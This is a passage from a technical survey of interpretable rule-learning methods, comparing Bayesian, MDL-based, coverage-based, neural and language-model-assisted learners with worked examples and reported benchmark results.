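Adding a second rule made the largest difference on all three datasets, though five rules did slightly better than two on the liver data. On the Pima data, test error rose with each rule after the second, while training error generally continued to fall. A perfect solver would not have prevented this, because a larger rule limit cannot worsen the best trade-off between accuracy and size on the training data. The two-rule models for Pima used an average of six conditions. Su and colleagues cite an older method that used 85 features and had a test error of 25.0%.

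Su and colleagues selected the best of the 18 penalties by test error, so the reported errors are somewhat too low, and differences of a point or less on such small datasets may be noise. A sweep over penalties can also miss models. In the eight-row example from the first section, the best two-condition list is on the Pareto front, but no penalty makes it the only optimum. At a penalty of one error per condition, it ties with the one-condition and three-condition lists, and at any other penalty one of them is better. Minimising error under a hard cap of two conditions would find it.

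## Experiments that let probability or code length set the size

Designers of exact learners have set the size penalty anywhere from a tenth of an error per condition to thousands of errors. Other learners derive the penalty from a probability model. Bayesian learners give every possible model a prior probability, which is lower for longer models. Learners that follow the minimum description length (MDL) principle penalize each rule by the number of bits it takes to write it down. A prior probability can be converted into a code length, and vice versa, because the best code for a model with prior probability p uses −log₂ p bits.

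### Priors on rule count and rule length

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, introduced Bayesian rule lists, in which each rule gives a probability instead of a class. Their list for passengers of the Titanic gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, then remaining third-class passengers 44%, remaining first-class passengers 96%, and everyone else 88%. The learner first collects a pool of short candidate rules that cover enough rows. It then looks for lists with a high posterior probability, which is proportional to

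probability of the labels given the list × prior probability of the list

The prior is a product of these factors:

- the number of rules m has a probability proportional to λ^m/m!, a Poisson distribution with a mean of about λ
- the length c of each rule has a probability proportional to η^c/c!
- all unused candidates of the chosen length are equally likely

For two classes, a rule that decides p positive and n negative rows multiplies the probability of the labels by p! n!/(p + n + 1)!. For a given number of rows, this factor is largest when all the rows belong to one class.

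In the ten-row table from the discussion of greedy learners, a row is positive if it has D and either A or B. Suppose the pool contains the four features and the five pairs that occur together in some row, and that λ = 3 and η = 1.

| List | Probability of the labels | Prior relative to the empty list | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1/2,310 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| If D | 1/224 | 0.5 | 0.0022 |
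| If A and D; else if B and D | 1/80 | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

The list "if D" is seven times as probable as the error-free list. With ten copies of every row, the error-free list would be about a billion times as probable as "if D", because the evidence grows with the number of rows and the prior doesn't change. More data therefore tends to produce longer lists.

The setting λ has limited influence, and the size of the pool often matters more. Raising λ from 3 to 8 still leaves "if D" almost three times as probable as the error-free list. If the pool holds 2,000 two-condition rules, choosing one divides the prior by 2,000, which adds 11 bits to the code length. Letham and colleagues set λ to 3 when they predicted strokes, but their lists had seven entries.

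They search with a random walk that moves, adds or removes one rule at a time and, in the long run, visits lists in proportion to their posterior probability. They then select the most probable visited list of roughly average length. Averaging the predictions of all visited lists can be more accurate, and on the stroke data it raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive row a higher probability than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) But nobody can read such an average. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) approximates the ideal average with a rule set and then removes surplus rules.

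In simulations with 100 candidate rules, the posterior concentrated on the true five-rule list as the number of rows rose from 100 to 5,000. On tic-tac-toe endgames, where X can win in eight ways, the learner found all eight winning rules and made no errors on held-out rows, while the tree learners C5.0 and CART reached 94% and 90% accuracy. But Letham and colleagues had set the prior's list-length parameter λ to 8 and its rule-length parameter η to 3, matching the known solution of eight rules with three conditions each.

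Bayesian rule sets use similar priors, but their rules are unordered. *Or's of And's for Interpretable Classification, with Application to Context-Aware Recommender Systems* (2015) offers Poisson and beta-binomial versions. In the beta-binomial version, every candidate of length l enters the set with the same unknown probability, which has a Beta(αₗ, βₗ) prior, so there are two settings for every rule length. With 1,000 candidates of length two, α = 1 and β = 499, the expected number of such rules is two. *Interpretable Patient Mortality Prediction with Multi-value Rule Sets* (2018) places a further prior, with its own settings, on the Poisson rate for the number of rules. *SOAR* (2020) learns separate rules for the positive and negative classes and doubles the number of settings.

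### The price of a rule in bits

MDL measures the length of the message needed to send a table's class labels to someone who already has the feature columns. The message must include the rule list, which adds to its length, but a good list makes the labels more predictable, so they take less space to encode. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total message.

Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, use the following code for a list over V yes-or-no columns:

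- a whole number k costs L(k) = 1.52 + log₂ k + log₂ log₂ k + … bits, counting only positive terms
- a rule with k conditions costs L(k) + k log₂ V bits
- with two classes, the labels of p positive and n negative rows that fall under one rule cost log₂[(p + n + 1)!/(p! n!)] bits

The last formula is the negative logarithm of the factor in Bayesian rule lists, so the two methods measure fit in the same way and differ only in the prior. L(k) grows slowly with k and does not require the user to specify an expected number of rules.

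As an example, take a table with 200 rows and 32 columns, and a list with two rules.

| Part of the list | Positive rows | Negative rows | Bits for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with one condition | 36 | 4 | 21.8 |
| Rule with two conditions | 27 | 3 | 16.9 |
| Default | 20 | 110 | 84.2 |

Encoding the labels with the rule list takes 123.0 bits. Encoding the list itself takes 21.6 bits, with 2.5 for the number of rules, 6.5 for the shorter rule and 12.5 for the longer one. The total is 144.5 bits, compared with 199 bits for the labels without any rules.

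Suppose the learner considers a third rule, with two conditions, that covers 10 positive and 2 negative rows previously left to the default. The labels now take 9.7 bits for these 12 rows and 53.4 bits for the remaining default rows, 21.1 bits fewer in total than without the rule. Encoding the rule requires 13.8 bits, including the extra bits for writing "three rules" instead of "two". The whole message is therefore 7.3 bits shorter, so the learner should add the rule.

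If the rule covered only 5 positive rows and 1 negative row, it would save 9.0 bits, which is less than it takes to encode. A one-condition rule for the same six rows would take only 7.8 bits to encode, so it would shorten the total. With 1,024 columns, each condition would take 10 bits instead of 5, and even the rule for 12 rows would take more bits to encode than it saves.

The code also determines how conditions trade off against errors. In a table with 130 columns, such as the Adult data in Pammer and colleagues' experiments, a condition takes 7 bits to encode. Under a rule that is right 90% of the time, a misclassified row takes 3.2 bits more than a correct one. A condition therefore adds about as many bits as two errors, regardless of the number of rows.

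### CLASSY and probabilistic rule lists

RIPPER uses code length to decide when to stop and which rules to delete, while CLASSY, Proença and van Leeuwen's learner, uses it to choose every rule. CLASSY starts with only a default rule and repeatedly adds the candidate that saves the most bits per row it covers, until no candidate reduces the total code length. Dividing the saving by the number of covered rows keeps broad but inaccurate rules from entering the list early, and gave a higher AUC than the undivided saving on 15 of 17 datasets.

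The 17 datasets had 150 to 48,842 rows and 2 to 18 classes. CLASSY's average accuracy on held-out rows was 82%, the same as RIPPER's and CART's. C5.0 averaged 84%, and a support vector machine, which produces no readable rules, averaged 87%. The table gives accuracy and total conditions on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | CLASSY | RIPPER | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 98%, 21 | 98%, 27 | 94%, 254 |
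| Waveform | 75%, 65 | 77%, 108 | 76%, 683 |
| Handwritten digits | 92%, 221 | 95%, 439 | 96%, 2,934 |
| Chess endgames | 50%, 483 | 52%, 2,688 | 78%, 48,826 |

CLASSY used significantly fewer conditions than C5.0, but the difference from RIPPER was not significant. C5.0's models were large partly because Proença and van Leeuwen chose the settings for C5.0 and CART by performance on the training data, which favours large trees. They emphasise AUC, on which CLASSY did better than RIPPER, but this measure puts RIPPER at a disadvantage because its rules predict classes, not probabilities. On the Adult data, CLASSY and RIPPER both classified 85% of rows correctly, but CLASSY's AUC was 0.89 and RIPPER's was 0.74.

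In Proença and van Leeuwen's experiment with different candidate pools, the pool that gave the shortest message also gave the highest AUC for 12 of the 17 datasets. This is better evidence for MDL than the result they regard as strong support, a correlation of −0.92 across the datasets between the relative length of the message on the training data and the AUC on test data. An easy dataset has predictable labels, which both shorten the message and raise the AUC, so this correlation would appear even if MDL were poor at choosing between two models for the same data.

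### TURS and rules that stand alone

The meaning of a rule in a CLASSY list depends on the rules before it. Rule sets can also have a hidden order if they use a tie-break to resolve conflicts between rules. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, give the example of a model that diagnoses flu in a patient with a fever. If a higher-ranked rule predicts dysentery for patients with blood in the stool, a full explanation of the flu diagnosis must add that this patient has none.

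Their learner, TURS, allows rules to overlap but penalizes overlapping rules that disagree. When several rules cover a row, its predicted probabilities are the class shares among all rows that at least one of these rules covers. Suppose one rule covers 100 rows, 90 of them positive, and another covers 100 rows, 20 of them positive. They share ten rows, all positive. Together they cover 190 rows, 100 of them positive, so the shared rows get a probability of 53% and their labels take 9.3 bits to encode. If the second rule also had 90 positive rows, the probability would be 89% and the labels would take only 1.6 bits. TURS therefore accepts a conflicting rule only if it saves more bits elsewhere than the conflict adds.

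Yang and van Leeuwen tested TURS on 31 public datasets with fivefold cross-validation and ran the other learners with default settings. The table shows each method's average results across the datasets. Lakkaraju and colleagues' interpretable decision sets and Zhang and Gionis's diverse rule sets failed on a few datasets, so their averages cover 30 and 28 datasets, respectively.

| Learner | Mean AUC | Median total conditions | Smallest to largest |
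|---|---|---|---|
| TURS | 0.91 | 12 | 1–726 |
| CLASSY | 0.90 | 16 | 2–940 |
| CN2 (unordered version) | 0.88 | 72 | 2–3,352 |
| RIPPER | 0.86 | 15 | 2–707 |
| Diverse rule sets | 0.81 | 120 | 0–741 |
| Interpretable decision sets | 0.72 | 14 | 8–19 |

Only the top three learners predict probabilities, so AUC compares those three fairly but understates the performance of the rest. TURS used fewer conditions than CLASSY on 19 datasets and more on 11, so dropping the rule order did not generally require larger models. But neither learner guarantees a readable model. On a dataset of medieval handwriting with 20,867 rows and 12 classes, TURS needed 726 conditions, because an MDL learner keeps adding rules as long as they reduce the total code length.

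To test whether people can read the rules independently, Yang and van Leeuwen picked one rule at random whenever several covered a test row and used its probability. This changed the AUC of TURS by less than 0.01 on every dataset. For CN2, which averages the probabilities of overlapping rules, it lowered the AUC by up to 0.24. On ten datasets the TURS rules never overlapped, so random picking could not change the AUC. The waveform data gave a stronger test because 51% of rows matched more than one rule, and there the AUC fell by 0.009. The default rule still depends on all the others, since it applies only when none of them covers a row.

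TURS also shows that the search can greatly affect size even when the objective stays the same. Before adding a condition to a rule, it checks whether splitting the rule's rows by that condition shortens the code for their labels. Yang and van Leeuwen tested this check on 100 artificial tables with 50 features, only one of which affected the class. With the check, TURS always found a single one-condition rule. Without it, TURS learned an average of 12.5 rules with 5.6 conditions each, and the message was longer (2,191 bits instead of 2,050), while the AUC was almost the same.

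### Coverage and overlap as goals

Other learners include several kinds of readability in one objective. Interpretable decision sets maximise a weighted sum of seven scores, which reward few rules, short rules, little overlap between rules for the same class, little overlap between rules for different classes, at least one rule per class, few wrongly covered rows and many correctly covered rows. The user sets the weights. With default weights, the method produced models of about the same size on every dataset in the table above, from simple problems to ones where TURS used hundreds of conditions.

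The objective for diverse rule sets rewards accurate rules and a large Jaccard distance between each pair of rules. The learner adds one rule at a time, sampling candidates from rows that no rule covers yet. Yang and van Leeuwen suggest that minimising overlap is too strict a goal and makes both diverse rule sets and interpretable decision sets less accurate, since overlap is harmless when rules agree. The default settings may also explain part of the accuracy gap, because interpretable decision sets came much closer to their competitors when Antony and colleagues tried a range of weights.

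Coverage matters because every row that the rules miss gets the same default prediction. In a model with rules for both classes, a loan applicant whom no rule covers learns only that most such applicants failed to repay, and can't point to a condition that is wrong or that might change. An expert can approve every rule without examining the reasoning behind that decision.

Antony and colleagues therefore maximise coverage directly and turn the other goals into limits. Their problem, CDPR (high coverage discriminative parsimonious rule sets), allows only candidate rules that have at most δ conditions and an accuracy of at least α. The learner selects up to γ of these rules that together cover as many rows as possible. No two selected rules may share more than a fraction β of either rule's rows.

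Without the limit on overlap, a simple greedy method has a guarantee because coverage is submodular, which means that adding a rule to a set never covers more new rows than adding it to a subset of that set. In the ten-row table, B AND D covers three positive rows on its own but adds only one if the set already contains C AND D.

Suppose the best set of γ rules covers F rows and the greedy set so far covers f. The best γ rules together cover at least F − f rows that the greedy set misses, so one of them must cover at least (F − f)/γ of those rows. The greedy method picks a rule that adds at least as many. Each step therefore closes at least 1/γ of the remaining gap, and after γ steps the greedy set covers at least

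1 − (1 − 1/γ)^γ

of F. This is 75% for two rules, 66% for seven and never less than 63%. In the ten-row table, a greedy learner that chooses C AND D and then A AND D covers five positive rows, and the best pair covers six.

The limit on overlap weakens the guarantee. Antony and colleagues' main algorithm, GRA, repeatedly selects the candidate with the highest coverage and discards those that overlap too much with it. Its guarantee also depends on d, the smallest number of candidates that overlap too much with any one selected rule. For seven rules and β = 0.4, the guarantee is 47% when d = 0 and 18% when d = 5.

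A faster algorithm, GDY, replaces the limit with a penalty on mean overlap. Antony and colleagues state that it achieves at least a quarter of the best possible objective value, but their proof requires the objective to be submodular, and it isn't. Suppose rules a and b share no rows, and rule e shares rows with a but not with b. Adding e to a alone raises the mean overlap more than twice as much as adding it to a and b together, because the larger set has more pairs to average over. Rule e therefore adds less to the objective when it joins the smaller set, which violates submodularity.

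Both algorithms worked well in the experiments, although neither has a tight guarantee. Antony and colleagues used ten UCI datasets and two tables of Alzheimer's patients and healthy subjects, one for detecting dementia and one for detecting mild cognitive impairment. For each dataset, they took between 160 and 1,530 candidate rules from boosted decision trees. GRA averaged 85% accuracy and GDY 84%, compared with 80% for RIPPER and 85% for a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. GRA matched the random forest on both Alzheimer's tables, with 87% accuracy for dementia and 74% for mild cognitive impairment.

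Both comparisons probably favor CDPR, because the forest's trees were limited to seven levels and RIPPER to ten rules. RIPPER classified only 66% of the Magic telescope data correctly, while always predicting the larger class would have given 65%. On the Adult data it reached 81%, compared with 85% in Proença and van Leeuwen's experiments.

Antony and colleagues also report more than 2.5 times the average coverage of the next best algorithm. That algorithm, interpretable decision sets, was next best in accuracy but left most test rows to the default. DefragTrees, a method that simplifies tree ensembles, had the next highest coverage at 90%, only seven percentage points below GRA and one below GDY. GRA's main advantages over DefragTrees were its much shorter rules, with at most four conditions instead of an average maximum of ten, and its accuracy, which was nine percentage points higher.

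High coverage doesn't ensure that the rules are highly accurate, because the objective doesn't distinguish a rule that barely meets the accuracy threshold α from one that is nearly perfect. In the experiments, α ranged from 60% to 95%. CDPR also leaves the default and the tie-break to the user, so its rules may still have a hidden order, which TURS avoids.

### How much tuning remains

CLASSY kept up with tuned rule learners while using the same settings on all 17 datasets, so it can save an analyst a good deal of tuning. Proença and van Leeuwen call it "virtually parameter-free", but they had to choose the candidate pool. They admitted rules with up to four conditions and a minimum coverage of 5% within a class, partly to keep each run under ten minutes. With a lower minimum, CLASSY learned many more rules on the Adult and chess data and had a higher AUC. On the ionosphere data, the AUC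 was three points lower with the lowest minimum than with the best one. The chess pool had only 1,384 candidates for 18 classes, which may explain part of the 28-point gap in accuracy between CLASSY and C5.0.

The choice of code also affects which rules are added. In the 200-row example, a one-condition rule for six rows saved 9.0 bits and took 7.8 to encode, so CLASSY would add it. TURS encodes rules and labels slightly differently, so the same rule would save 8.8 bits but take 10.7 to encode, and TURS would leave it out. Both codes are reasonable, and neither is more correct. Cutting a numeric feature into more intervals during binarisation adds columns, so CLASSY needs more bits to encode every condition. TURS avoids fixed columns but requires choosing the number of candidate cut points, which Yang and van Leeuwen set to 20 per feature.

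For Bayesian rule lists, the evidence on tuning is harder to interpret. Proença and van Leeuwen ran SBRL, a faster version from 2017, with λ = 5 and η = 1, then reran it with λ set to the number of rules the first run had found. On tic-tac-toe, SBRL learned six rules and reached only 81% accuracy, although Letham and colleagues' version had found the perfect list. Proença and van Leeuwen attribute this to the Poisson prior, which they say keeps the model close to the expected size.

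The prior alone can't explain such a large difference. A list that misclassifies 19% of the roughly 860 training rows needs at least 325 bits for the labels. The list of eight correct rules needs fewer than 60 bits for the labels, and its prior adds about 100 bits at these settings if the pool has 300 candidates. The correct list therefore has a far higher posterior probability, and SBRL must have missed it because the random walk was too short or the pool lacked some of the eight rules. Changing only λ and η might improve the result by giving the search a better starting point, but a longer search or a larger pool would address the cause more directly.

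## Experiments with neural networks and language models that produce rules

Greedy learners add one condition at a time, and exact solvers slow down sharply on large tables. Neural networks can instead search for rules by adjusting all the conditions of all the rules together. Each training step uses the gradient to move the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This approach needs no list of candidate rules and can process a large table in batches, but it does not prove that the resulting rule set is the best of its size. More recently, researchers have also used language models to write the rules.

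### A network that is a rule set

DR-Net is a simple design with two layers, which Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) presented in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*. Each neuron in the first layer is a rule with one weight per feature. A positive weight means that the feature must be 1, a negative weight means that it must be 0, and a zero weight leaves the feature out of the rule. The neuron computes

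y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

The neuron outputs 1 if y is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. y is 1 when every condition holds, and each condition that fails lowers it by the absolute size of its weight. With weights of 0.7 for A and 1.2 for D and zeros elsewhere, the neuron computes the rule A AND D. For a row with both features, y is 1. For a row with only A, y is −0.2, so the output is 0. The sizes of the weights affect training but not the finished rule.

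The second layer has a single neuron, which adds the outputs of the selected rules and subtracts 0.5. The result is positive if at least one of these rules holds, so this neuron computes an OR and the whole network represents a DNF.

The yes-or-no outputs make such a network hard to train. Suppose a positive row fails one condition of a rule, and this condition has a weight of 0.3. Then y is 0.7 and the rule outputs 0. Lowering the weight to 0.29 raises y to 0.71, but the output is still 0 and the row is still misclassified. Small changes in the weights almost never change the error, so the gradient is almost always zero and can't be used to adjust the weights.

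Straight-through estimation avoids this problem by applying the cutoff when the network makes a prediction and ignoring it when computing the gradient, as if the neuron's output were y. In the example, a higher y would help, and a smaller weight on the failed condition raises y, so training moves the weight from 0.3 towards 0. If the weight reaches 0, the condition disappears and the rule covers the row. The substitute gradient is a heuristic, so a training step based on it can increase the error. DR-Net sets this gradient to zero when y is below 0, so a row that fails heavily weighted conditions does not influence the rule.

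Ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so almost every feature would remain in every rule. DR-Net therefore attaches an on-off switch to each weight and learns the probability that the switch is on. Its size penalty is λ times

(1/m) × [Σ qⱼ + Σ qⱼ Σ πᵢⱼ]

Here m is the number of rules available, qⱼ is the probability that the model includes rule j, and πᵢⱼ is the probability that rule j includes condition i. The two parts in the brackets are the expected number of rules and the expected total number of conditions. A rule that the model is certain to include, with three certain conditions, adds 4 to the sum, while a rule with ten certain conditions but a 10% chance of inclusion adds 1.1. Training alternates between improving the rules and choosing among them, so it can delete a redundant rule or restore a deleted one, which plain separate-and-conquer can't do.

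Qiao and colleagues compared DR-Net with other learners on four datasets, allowing the network up to 50 rules. The table gives test accuracy and size for three of the datasets, where size is the number of rules plus the total number of conditions. HELOC contains data on applicants for home equity credit.

| Learner | Magic telescope | Adult | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-Net | 84.4%, 109 | 83.0%, 86 | 69.7%, 14 |
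| Column generation | 83.7%, 113 | 82.7%, 120 | 68.7%, 3 |
| Bayesian rule sets | 81.4%, 40 | 79.4%, 17 | 69.4%, 17 |
| RIPPER | 82.2%, 189 | 81.7%, 118 | 69.7%, 73 |
| Random forest | 86.5% | 82.6% | 70.3% |
| Six-layer neural network | 87.1% | 84.3% | 70.6% |

DR-Net was the most accurate rule learner on all four datasets, but some of its leads are not convincing. On HELOC, the differences are well within the margin of error, and column generation used only about one rule with two conditions. On Adult, RIPPER reached 85% in Proença and van Leeuwen's experiments, two percentage points more than DR-Net did in this comparison. Qiao and colleagues restricted the rule learners to settings that produce small models, which may have lowered RIPPER's accuracy.

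The smallest adequate rule set for a real dataset is unknown, so we can't check whether a learner has found it. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (Kusters, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests learners on 10,000 rows generated from known rules. In the simplest case, a row was positive if x₀ > 0.25 or x₁ < 0.5. Column generation found a perfect model with two one-condition rules, and RIPPER used five rules. DR-Net, which is trained by gradient descent, was 99% accurate but used 28 rules averaging 1.6 conditions. Kusters and colleagues ran the competing methods with default settings, and a stronger size penalty might have removed many of DR-Net's rules. Still, the result shows that gradient training can leave many redundant rules in an almost perfectly accurate model.

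Their own network, R2N, avoids straight-through estimation. It computes each yes-or-no weight as σ(u/τ), where u is a real number, σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a temperature that falls during training. For u = 1, the weight is 0.73 at τ = 1 and above 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. Gradients exist throughout training, and the weights end up very close to 0 or 1. R2N also learns its own conditions, such as x₀ + 0.5x₁ > 0.5. On the Magic data it reached 86% accuracy with six rules, while DR-Net reached 84% with 18. But a learned condition can combine several features with different weights and still count as one, so R2N's advantage in readability is smaller than the rule counts suggest.

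### Deeper networks and ordered rules

Later networks changed the form of the model as well as the training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced RRL in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*. It puts AND nodes and OR nodes side by side in each logical layer. Two such layers can express both DNF and CNF, so RRL can represent an AND of two-way ORs without the exponentially many terms that a DNF would need. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the formulas.

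RRL keeps two versions of the network. The discrete version rounds the weights of the logical layers to 0 or 1 and makes the predictions. Training computes how the discrete version's output should change and uses that correction to update a continuous version, whose weights have usable gradients. Wang and colleagues call this gradient grafting.

The continuous version replaces AND with a product, Π [1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ)], whose gradient can also nearly vanish when a table has many features. If 100 features are all 0 and each has a weight of 0.1, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, and its slope with respect to any one weight is only about 0.00003 in size. RRL passes the product v through the function 1/(1 − ln v), which also runs from 0 to 1 but falls much more slowly. In this example the slope becomes about 0.008, nearly 300 times larger.

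*Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023) reports that networks with four logical layers didn't converge well under the original grafting method. With a hierarchical version of grafting, networks with three logical layers converged better than those with one or two on both datasets tested.

RL-Net (Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen, 2023) produces a rule list instead of a rule set. *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) used a separate DR-Net model to recognise each hand gesture from radar signals, but the resulting rule sets were not mutually exclusive, so several gestures could match the same row. RL-Net solves this by applying only the first matching rule in its list, and its accuracy was about 90%. However, the fixed order hindered the training of the early rules, which a reader has to check most often, and pruning then removed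 many of them.

NeuRules, published by Xu, Walter and Vreeken in 2025, learns the order of the rules together with their conditions and the cut points for numeric features, whereas DR-Net depends on cut points chosen before training.

### How TT-Sparse turns nodes into formulas

In DR-Net, the network's structure is already a DNF. TT-Sparse (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) instead trains small nodes that aren't written as rules and converts each one into a formula afterwards. This is feasible because each node has only k yes-or-no inputs. A node with k = 6 has 64 possible input patterns, so a program can compute its output for all of them, whereas a node with 20 inputs would have more than a million.

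The node has to learn which k features to read. It keeps a score sᵢ for each feature and uses the k features with the highest scores. This choice blocks gradients just as DR-Net's cutoff does, because a small change in a score usually leaves the same features selected. For the gradient, TT-Sparse therefore replaces the choice with a "soft top-k":

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

The constant c is set so that the values πᵢ add up to k. Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, with k = 3 and τ = 0.1. The values of π are then about 1.00, 0.97, 0.64 and 0.39. The node uses A, B and C for prediction, but D still receives a gradient, so it can replace C later. C and D receive most of the gradient because they are closest to the boundary between selected and unselected features.

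The node then computes a weighted sum of its selected inputs, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. For example, if it has learned A + B + C − 1.5 > 0 on the ten-row table used for the greedy learners, it outputs 1 when at least two of the three features are present.

| A | B | C | Total | Output | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | yes |
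| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | no |

Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a method from the 1950s for simplifying logic circuits, converts this table into a short DNF. It merges patterns with output 1 that differ in a single feature, and drops that feature. For example, 011 and 111 differ only in A, so they merge into B AND C. In the same way, 101 and 111 give A AND C, and 110 and 111 give A AND B. No further merging is possible. The method then looks for the smallest selection that covers every pattern with output 1, and here it needs all three rules:

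(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

This formula has six conditions. But no training row contains both A and B, so the last two patterns in the table never occur in the data. TT-Sparse treats such patterns as free, meaning that the formula may give either output for them. It can still use them for merging, but it has to cover only 011 and 101. The shorter formula

(A AND C) OR (B AND C)

is now enough, with four conditions.

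On a new row with A and B but not C, the trained node outputs 1 and the shorter formula outputs 0. The disagreement doesn't matter if such a row can't exist, for example because A and B are two categories of the same column, or because the pattern requires someone to be over 65 but not over 50. Other patterns are missing from the data only because they are rare, and for these the formula gives whichever output makes it shorter. The node's output has no direct support in the data either, but it at least extends a pattern learned from other rows.

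Soegeng and colleagues measured the average number of conditions per node over 28 datasets, with five runs on each.

| Inputs per node (k) | All patterns fixed | Unseen patterns free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 7.1 |

At k = 3, treating unseen patterns as free removes a quarter of the conditions, and at k = 6 it removes almost two thirds. Larger nodes have more possible patterns, so more of them never appear in the training data. Much of the compactness of the largest nodes therefore comes from leaving their output for unseen patterns unspecified. With free patterns, the conversion that Soegeng and colleagues call exact is exact only for patterns in the training data. Test accuracy should therefore be measured with the shortened formulas if those are what people will use.

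A node that computes a weighted sum can't represent every function of its inputs. With three inputs, it can represent only 104 of the 256 possible functions, and parity is not one of them. Soegeng and colleagues built a more flexible node that can represent all 256, but the weighted-sum node did better on 24 of 27 real datasets. The restriction therefore seems to do little harm and may reduce overfitting.

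### Limiting the inputs during training

Soegeng and colleagues tested whether the limit on inputs has to apply during training. They compared TT-Sparse with three alternatives that used the same nodes and the same conversion into formulas:

- **L0 gates** start with all features connected and penalise the number of open connections.
- **L1 with pruning** penalises the size of the weights and then deletes the smallest ones.
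- **Magnitude top-k** trains with an L1 penalty and then keeps the k largest weights in each node.

The table gives predictive performance and the total number of conditions on four datasets. Performance is AUC for the first three and R², the share of variance explained, for the fourth, where the task is to predict the age of abalones.

| Method | Heart disease | Diabetes | Yeast | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
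| TT-Sparse | 0.931, 11 | 0.829, 7 | 0.826, 110 | 0.512, 61 |
| L0 gates | 0.893, 55 | 0.757, 11 | 0.811, 123 | about 0, 1 |
| L1 with pruning | 0.902, 155 | 0.676, 17 | 0.798, 96 | 0.152, 3 |
| Magnitude top-k | 0.904, 321 | 0.716, 20 | 0.812, 133 | 0.152, 4 |

On the heart and diabetes data, TT-Sparse was more accurate and smaller than every alternative. The heart test set has only about 184 patients, so an AUC lead of 0.03 is weak evidence, but a model with 11 conditions is far smaller than one with 155 or 321. The results are less clear on yeast, where L1 with pruning gave a slightly smaller model, and on abalone, where the alternatives had at most four conditions, so their low scores partly reflect their size.

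Soegeng and colleagues explain the differences by how the networks store information. A network with no limit on inputs per node spreads what it learns over many connections, so deleting most of them later destroys that information. With L0 gates, two of the five diabetes runs didn't produce nodes small enough to convert. A network limited to k inputs per node has to learn a compact solution from the start. Magnitude top-k ends with the same number of inputs as TT-Sparse but performs worse, which suggests that TT-Sparse's separate scores for selecting features also help.

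TT-Sparse performed well in Soegeng and colleagues' wider comparison on 28 datasets, though all three authors are affiliated with a company that sells products based on TT-Sparse.

### The rest of a TT-Sparse model

The finished model isn't a plain DNF. It gives each node's formula a weight, adds weighted terms for single features, and converts the total into a probability. One of Soegeng and colleagues' models for heart disease has a size of 15:

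- −0.83 if the patient has non-anginal chest pain
- +0.97 if exercise causes angina
- +1.13 if a segment of the exercise electrocardiogram is flat
- +1.40 if a formula with three rules and seven conditions holds
- −1.03 if a formula with two rules and four conditions holds
- −1.04 for everyone

Suppose a patient has exercise angina and a flat segment, and meets none of the conditions for the two negative formula terms. If the first formula holds, the total is 2.46 and the predicted probability of disease is 92%. If it doesn't, the total is 1.06 and the probability is 74%. A reader therefore has to evaluate every formula and add up the weights, as with RuleFit.

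Under one rule in the first formula, cholesterol below about 168 raises the predicted risk for patients without typical or atypical angina. This looks medically backwards. The rule probably arises because the public heart data record many missing cholesterol values as 0. A reader can notice such a problem because the model is short enough to inspect.

The size count is less informative when a model contains numeric terms. A TT-Sparse model for classifying irises has a size of 7 but contains 13 weights and constants. It multiplies four flower measurements by weights that differ between the three species. Performance fell when Soegeng and colleagues removed the direct links from single features to the output, so some of TT-Sparse's accuracy comes from a linear model rather than from its rules.

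### Rules written by a language model

CLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues presented in October 2026, replaces the search for rules with a language model. It keeps SLIPPER's boosting loop, which gives more weight to rows that the current rules get wrong. In each round:

1. The program draws up to 100 training rows, favouring those with high weights.
2. It sends them to the language model and asks for one rule, a set of conditions joined by AND, written as a short Python function.
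3. It scores the rule on all the training rows, not just the 100 in the prompt.
4. It keeps the rule if it separates the classes well enough and otherwise adjusts the default, then updates the row weights.

Most of the experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model. The finished rule set runs without any language model.

In some versions, the language model can also query how much positive and negative weight a condition covers. In one run on the Adult data, it tested the rule "married, at least 13 on the education scale, and working at least 40 hours a week" for people with high incomes. The rule covered positive rows with 14.1% of the total weight and negative rows with 2.1%. Adding "aged 30 or over" lowered the negative share to 1.6% and left the positive share unchanged, so the model submitted the longer rule. SLIPPER's formula gives this rule a weight of 1.04.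 In a later round, the program rejected the model's rule for married managers because it didn't separate the remaining rows well enough.

Kumar and colleagues also limited SLIPPER to 100 sampled rows per round to compare its greedy search fairly with the language model. They ran each method ten times on seven datasets. The "hints" in the table give the best single condition for each feature, which SLIPPER's search finds using all the training rows.

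| Method | Error with 250 rows | Error with 1,200 rows | Median rules with 1,200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, 100-row samples | 23.2% | 22.5% | 8 |
| SLIPPER, 100-row samples | 24.0% | 23.4% | 5.5 |
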